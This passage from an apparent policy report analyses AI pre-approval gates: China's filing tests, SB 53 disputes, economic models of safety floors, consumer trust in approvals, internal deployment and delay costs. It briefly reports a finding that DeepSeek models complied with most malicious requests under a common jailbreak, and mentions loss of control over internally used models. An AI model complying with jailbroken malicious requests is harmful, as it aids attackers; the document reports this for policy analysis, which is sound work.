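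A technical standard published in February 2024 set out how developers should assess themselves and listed 31 kinds of risk. The first group covered violations of "core socialist values", including threats to state power and national unity. The others covered discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. Developers had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them and show that at least 90% of its answers were acceptable. They also had to prepare a set of questions the model should refuse and a set it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, so a developer couldn't pass by making the model refuse everything.

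Regulators check these results themselves. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials from China's internet regulator were putting their own questions, many about politics, to models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one company told the newspaper that the company's model had failed at first for unclear reasons and had taken months to pass. China is therefore at step 5 of the scale, where regulators run independent tests and can refuse approval. Uncertainty about how to pass probably makes developers prepare more broadly, as secret tests did in the earlier example, but it also wastes their time.

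China's approval gate is therefore demanding, but the tests it requires have little to do with catastrophic risk. The 2024 standard included an instruction to pay attention to models that might deceive people or help make malware and biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for these dangers. A developer that wants approval has to spend money on political filters, while testing whether its model helps with a pathogen does not improve its chances.

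Some test results fit this prediction. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. DeepSeek's models also repeated Chinese government positions more often. These results are weak evidence about the gate, though, because CAISI tested downloaded copies of the weights, not the filed service. CAISI also belongs to a government that competes with China, and DeepSeek had much less money than the American developers, which alone could explain poor safeguards. Somebody would have to compare the same developer's testing with and without the filing to learn whether it took effort away from other tests.

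### Do developers do what they publish?

Researchers have mostly measured what developers publish, which is easier than checking whether it is true. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers lead, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The 2025 index used harder questions, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive, but 40 is still a low score. Both scores are from before SB 53 took effect.

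A 2025 study by Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against risk management practices in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The standard was demanding, and some of the researchers belong to an organization that rates AI companies' safety. Still, the result supports the worry about letting developers write their own rules, since a company can follow its framework perfectly and still manage its risks badly.

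Developers have also been late with promised reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. Sixty British members of parliament accused the company of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting its public commitments, and it had described the early release as experimental. Even if nobody checks the contents of the summary that SB 53 requires, a large developer must now publish it before or when it makes a new frontier model available to the public, whatever it calls the release.

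The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. It claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cyber capability. According to the group, the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own, which OpenAI hadn't put in place. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It said the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also act autonomously over long periods, which this one couldn't, and that it would clarify the framework's wording.

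In this dispute, SB 53 worked in one respect, because an outsider could compare a published promise with a published report and allege a violation. The dispute also shows how much an unclear promise helps the developer. Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project, the fine for that violation couldn't exceed $1 million. The group could find the alleged breach only because OpenAI had disclosed the relevant facts, and the same method wouldn't reveal an invented test result.

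Enforcement so far provides little evidence of how well these laws check what developers report. New York's and Illinois's laws haven't started to apply, and the European Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models only since August. No published study compares what developers tested before and after any of these laws, or measures how many of their published results are accurate. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency office must summarize incident reports each year, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymous and combine all developers, so readers won't be able to tell which company had the incidents or whether it had reported its tests honestly.

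## When can a gate do more harm than having none?

A gate can do more harm than having none only if it removes protection people would otherwise have had, such as the tests developers run for their own reasons, or keeps a model from people who would benefit from it. Otherwise, a gate that fails may only waste some money and leave the public as exposed as before.

### A low floor on the companies that adapt models

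Many AI products pass through two companies. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it for a particular job, such as screening patients. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a minimum safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the finished product less safe.

In the simplest version of their theory, safety is a single number. The developer raises it from zero to β₀, and the adapter then raises it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so the revenue is rβ₁. The developer gets a share δ of the revenue, which the two companies agree on before either invests. The profits are:

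Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. The cost rises with the square of the level of safety, so each extra bit of safety costs more than the last.

Suppose the companies split the revenue equally (δ = 0.5), r is 2, and both cost numbers are 1. The adapter adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.5. The developer also does best by investing 0.5. The finished product has a safety of 1, and each company earns 0.75.

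Now suppose a regulator bans finished products with a safety below 0.9, a floor that this product already meets. If the developer stops investing in safety, the adapter has to supply the whole 0.9 itself or give up the product. Supplying it costs 0.81 and brings in 0.9, so the adapter keeps the product, with a profit of only 0.09. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Without the floor, ending its investment would have cut the developer's profit to 0.5, because the adapter would have added only 0.5 of safety.

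Other floors in the same formulas give these results:

| Floor on the adapter | Floor on the developer | Developer's safety (β₀) | Final safety (β₁) | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | None | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 | None | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
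| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A safety floor that applies only to the adapter makes the product less safe if it is set between 0.75 and 1, and the loss is greatest just above 0.75. Below 0.75, the developer earns more by investing as before. Between 1 and 4, the product is safer than it was without the floor, although the developer leaves the adapter with no profit. Above 4, at least one of the two companies would lose money, so there is no product.

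Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires in this simple version as long as each company gets some of the revenue. The range of harmful floors is wider when the developer gets the larger share. In the example, the range runs from 0.9 to 1 if the developer gets 20% of the revenue, and from about 0.61 to 1 if the developer gets 80%.

The "weak" regulation in the paper's title is a low minimum standard that every company meets because the penalties for breaking it are strict. A weak gate may instead set a high standard but accept unchecked records as proof. Combining the two could be worse than either, because the developer would leave safety work to the company adapting its model, which could then fabricate the records.

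Even a fairly low floor on the developer solves the problem. In the example, a developer floor of 0.4 makes it unprofitable to leave the work to the adapter, and final safety returns to 1. Somewhat higher floors on both companies make the product safer and raise each company's profit to 0.84. The companies couldn't reach that result by promising each other to invest more. Once the developer had invested the promised 0.6, the adapter would earn slightly more by stopping at 1.1 than by continuing to 1.2, and the developer would end up with 0.74, less than it started with. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

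They find the same pattern when companies also choose how well the product performs. In one example with three adapters, a floor on the adapters alone makes two of the three products less safe, and adding a floor on the developer prevents this.

The main federal proposals for frontier AI apply to the original developer, so this theory is mostly a warning against moving the duty to companies that build on that developer's models. The theory also matters most for safety that customers pay for, because a floor can backfire only if it is below the safety level companies would have reached without it. For harms to strangers, that level may be close to zero, so there is very little safety for a floor to reduce.

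### Why another model finds no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar market and reaches the opposite result. One provider supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The model lowers the companies' costs but also causes accidents, for instance by giving customers unqualified legal advice. The provider and the companies can both reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training. Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for either the provider or the companies never lowers the total amount of safety work.

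Tsoy attributes the different result to how Laufer and colleagues treat costs, competition and bargaining. Costs matter because a company in Tsoy's theory pays the same for each extra unit of safety data, however much it has already bought, so it aims for the same total whatever the provider supplies. If that total is 100 units and the provider's work is worth 40, the company adds 60. A floor of 90 changes nothing, because the company would have reached 100 even if the provider had done no safety work. In Laufer and colleagues' theory, safety gets more expensive as the adapter adds more, so the adapter stops after adding 0.5 and the final level depends on where the developer left off.

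The effect of a safety floor also depends on when payment is agreed. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it can charge more for a safer model. If a floor of 120 makes the company buy more data, the provider still supplies its 40, because it would lose more in fees than it saved by doing less. In Laufer and colleagues' theory, the developer agrees its share of the revenue before doing its safety work, so it loses nothing by cutting back as long as the adapter makes up the difference.

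Neither theory clearly fits frontier AI better. Developers usually set access prices after building a model, as in Tsoy's theory, but safety work probably does get harder the further an adapter takes it. Both theories assume perfect enforcement, and neither includes a test on real companies. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and warns that a very strict floor could make companies stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market.

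In all the theories, a minimum safety standard for the original developer doesn't make the product less safe unless it is so strict that the developer gives up. The risk that a gate would make the product less safe is therefore a fairly weak objection to imposing one on frontier developers.

### When people trust an approval too much

Approval can change how people use a product even if it doesn't change the product. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, argue that this is one of the main benefits of a gate. They start with Carpenter and Ting's theory, in which a regulator's high standard for approval leads a firm to run more experiments. They then add users who try one product at a time, learn from experience how good it is, and switch when another looks better.

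The experiments leave users less uncertain about approved products, so users switch to better products sooner, even if the regulator has barely improved average quality. They also respond more to a lower price, because they worry less about the cheaper product's flaws. Carpenter and colleagues point to a 2003 study by Law, which found that Americans consumed more of some foods after states began to regulate them. That fits their theory, although the state food laws weren't approval gates. The effect may also be smaller than their theory implies, since people who can easily drop a product might be happy to try an uncertain one.

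The benefit depends on the quality of the experiments. In the theory, everyone can see the results, the experiments are unbiased, and nobody can predict how they will turn out. A developer at a weak gate can break all three conditions by keeping its failed runs secret and choosing tests it knows its model will pass. Carpenter and colleagues warn in their 2009 working paper, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, that users who don't notice a bias in the information will still switch more readily, but not necessarily to products that are good for them.

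A hypothetical example shows when misplaced trust in a gate makes a user worse off. A hospital is considering a medical model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cost the hospital 100. The hospital's own check costs 3 and catches a dangerous model half the time. Without a gate, the hospital runs the check, and its expected cost is 3 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 8. If a regulator approves the model and the hospital believes that only 1% of approved models are dangerous, the check no longer seems worth 3, so the hospital skips it. Its expected cost then falls to 1 if the developer ran full tests, but rises to 10 if the developer made up its results, which is worse than the 8 it would face with no gate.

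Across many models, the gate leaves the hospital worse off on average only if developers invented more than about 78% of the approved records. That threshold would be lower if approval also persuaded many more hospitals to use such models, because each false record would then endanger more patients.

If people distrust the regulator, they keep up their own checks, but approval also does much less to raise their confidence. A weak gate can't reliably keep bad products off the market, although Carpenter and colleagues note that even a poorly trusted regulator can do so.

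More checking helps because it gives the public better grounds for trusting an approval, but advertising the approval more widely without more checking makes the problem worse. A regulator that can't afford to check could at least state on the certificate that it relied on the developer's own results. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits would give it a standard way to disclose this.

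### When careful developers lose their advantage

A careful developer can sometimes earn back the cost of testing because cautious customers prefer its model. A weak gate could remove this advantage by giving every developer the same certificate.

In the earlier worked example, releasing a model after full tests costs the developer 13.7 more than releasing it untested. Suppose publishing the results wins the developer 20 in extra sales, so it runs the tests even without a gate. A regulator then begins to certify every model that comes with a good record, and customers stop looking beyond the certificate, so the developer loses the extra 20. The developer now does best by running a test that no model can fail, and society's expected cost rises from 42.7 to 201.

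*Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (2016) argues that no firm invests in quality unless buyers learn which firms did, in which case some new firms invest to earn a good reputation. The paper also argues that simple regulation can strengthen this effect, so a regulator doesn't have to weaken reputation. The regulator could publish each developer's results along with the certificate, so customers could still tell careful developers from careless ones.

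At least some customers would probably still read the test results rather than rely on the certificate alone. A bank that plans to give an AI agent access to its accounts has good reason to do so. Developers would most easily lose the commercial advantage of better testing with customers who can't judge a test, and that advantage was always small for risks to people other than the customer.

Honest developers also lose time. If full tests delay a launch by two weeks and each week costs 20, an honest developer ends up 52.7 behind a rival that fabricates its test record, a gap of about a tenth of the deployment's value. Even without a gate, careful developers are behind careless ones. A weak gate puts every developer that is unwilling to lie at the same disadvantage, including those that wouldn't otherwise have tested, and some of them may eventually decide to lie too.

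Demanding more evidence without checking it would give dishonest developers a larger advantage over honest ones, because they would avoid more work by inventing their records. Repeating a few tests and punishing false records would reduce that advantage.

### Models that stay inside the company

A gate at deployment doesn't cover models that a company uses only for its own work. This gap makes the gate worse than having none only if it leads a developer to keep a model internal that it would otherwise have released. Outside researchers then never get to test the model, and the public may not know it exists. Other internal use isn't a result of the gate, since developers can use models internally without approval today, and many would do so for months before a release under any rules.

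Whether a developer keeps a model internal to avoid review depends on how much a release would add. Suppose a model brings in 400 through internal use, which continues during the review, and a public release would add another 100. Each week of review costs the developer 10 of that 100, and full tests cost 13.7 more than none. Applying is then worthwhile if the developer expects the review to take eight weeks or less, but not if it expects nine. A slower or more demanding review at deployment therefore leads developers to keep more models internal. They may do so more often as AI systems take on more of their research, since an advantage in research could be worth more than public sales.

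Keeping a model inside the company can also reduce some dangers. A criminal can't ask an unreleased model for help with a pathogen unless someone steals it. Theft of the weights and loss of control remain possible, and internal use may make loss of control more likely if the model has broad access to the company's systems. Whether the public is worse off depends on whether a particular model is more dangerous in internal use than it would be if released, and nobody has good estimates of either danger.

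*Certified Safe* argues that regulators of frontier AI should act from early development until after deployment, partly because a developer might otherwise avoid the rules by using a model internally. Moving the gate would address this problem better than raising its standard. A regulator could require approval before employees use a highly capable model for ordinary work, or it could place evaluators inside the company. Making the final gate stricter while leaving internal use unregulated would give developers another reason not to apply for approval. But requiring approval for internal use would also have drawbacks, since developers learn about a model partly by using it, and a broad rule could delay safety research that depends on such use.

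### Delay and the cost of applying

Every gate delays the release of some good models. In the worked example, a gate that reliably gets the developer to run full tests lowers society's expected cost by 157.3. If each week of delay costs the developer and its would-be users a combined 40, excluding sales that move to a rival, a delay of just under four weeks cancels that benefit. If a dangerous release would cost society 20,000 instead of 2,000, the gate would remain worthwhile for delays of up to about 44 weeks. Much of the disagreement about approval gates comes from different estimates of this harm, because people who expect only moderate harm have good reason to object to even a short delay.

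Evidence on the trade-off between testing and delay is better for medical devices than for AI. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared the United States, where the FDA requires proof that a device is safe and effective, with the European Union, where private bodies certified only safety. More testing gives doctors better information but delays new devices and makes them more expensive to launch. They estimated that the American rules were close to the best balance for the devices they studied, and that Europe would have gained from more testing before sale. This suggests a demanding gate can be worth the delay. However, devices stay on the market much longer than most frontier models, so the same delay would cost an AI developer a larger share of a model's sales.

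Fixed costs matter most to small developers. Full tests that cost 20 use up 4% of the value of a release worth 500, but half the value of one worth 40. A large company can also spread the cost of compliance staff over many products. When officials reviewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI could send technical experts to Washington to answer questions, which would be much harder for a company with 30 employees. A large developer might welcome an expensive gate because it keeps rivals out, so its support for regulation doesn't prove that the regulation benefits the public.

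For now, fixed costs aren't a strong objection to a gate that covers only the most expensive models, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training can afford to test. They would become a bigger problem if training got cheaper and the computing threshold stayed the same, since smaller companies would then cross it. Raising the threshold as costs fall would protect those companies but could exempt dangerous models. A regulator could instead keep dangerous small models subject to the gate and pay for some of their tests.

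Replacing the gate with a voluntary certificate would also reduce these harms, since companies could sell uncertified models. But *Regulation of charlatans in high skill professions* argues that certification still reduces competition, although less than licensing does. Large customers might refuse to buy from a small AI company that lacks the certificate, even though the sale would be legal.

The way a regulator makes its gate stricter has a large effect on delay. Hiring more testers and agreeing on the requirements while a model is still in training can improve the evidence without making developers wait longer. Requiring more documents without hiring anyone to read them adds to the wait, and the evidence gets no better.

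### Would pre-approval slow innovation without making AI safer?

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Castro makes a broader case against approval gates. He was responding to a White House official's suggestion that advanced models should be "proven safe" before release, like drugs. He accepts that concerns about AI and cybersecurity are legitimate, but he thinks a gate would hold back American companies while determined attackers got similar models elsewhere.

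Nobody has proposed an AI gate as slow as the aviation reviews on which his argument about speed relies. He says the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft, which would be absurd for AI developers, who often work in cycles of months. The American AI Security Act allows at most 60 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after its restricted preview began. A better version of the objection is that reviews this short may miss a great deal, so they could delay developers without making the public much safer.

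Castro also argues that other countries will go on producing advanced models, including some whose weights anyone can download. He compares this to limits on encryption, which burden mainstream American providers but don't stop criminals from using foreign products. This is a serious problem for any gate that applies in only one country, especially when the reviewed model is not far ahead of foreign ones. If attackers can already download something equally capable, delaying the American model does almost nothing for safety. But if the American model is six months ahead, a one-month review gives the government time to find dangerous abilities and warn the people who would have to defend against them.

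For cybersecurity, Castro would rather repair the insecure code and outdated systems that criminals already exploit without advanced AI. This is good advice with or without a gate, and a gate can help, because a review can give software companies the time they need to fix the weaknesses a new model can find. But repairing software does nothing about biological weapons, and Castro's article deals mainly with cyberattacks.

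He also objects to the comparison with drugs because he regards AI models as information products, closer to software or speech. American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission first, so courts may well limit an approval law. But the comparison with speech doesn't show that a gate would fail to make AI safer, and a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself does more than publish information.

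His strongest argument is that officials could use a gate to punish companies they dislike. He notes that Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War would have looked very different if the government could easily have held up the company's models. The June order against Fable 5 suggests he was right to worry, and Londoño of the Cato Institute later made a similar complaint. But the government gave that order without an approval law. A law with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal might therefore restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, though one that let them refuse approval for any reason would restrain them less.

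Castro would instead give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers. He says the major developers have generally not objected to government testing, and that most already take part voluntarily. His proposal would preserve much of what the government learns from testing, with little delay. It would do less than a gate to change a developer's behavior, because a company could refuse to take part or release a model after a bad result. Castro's evidence is about developers that already cooperate, so it can't show how many others would refuse testing or release a model that did badly.
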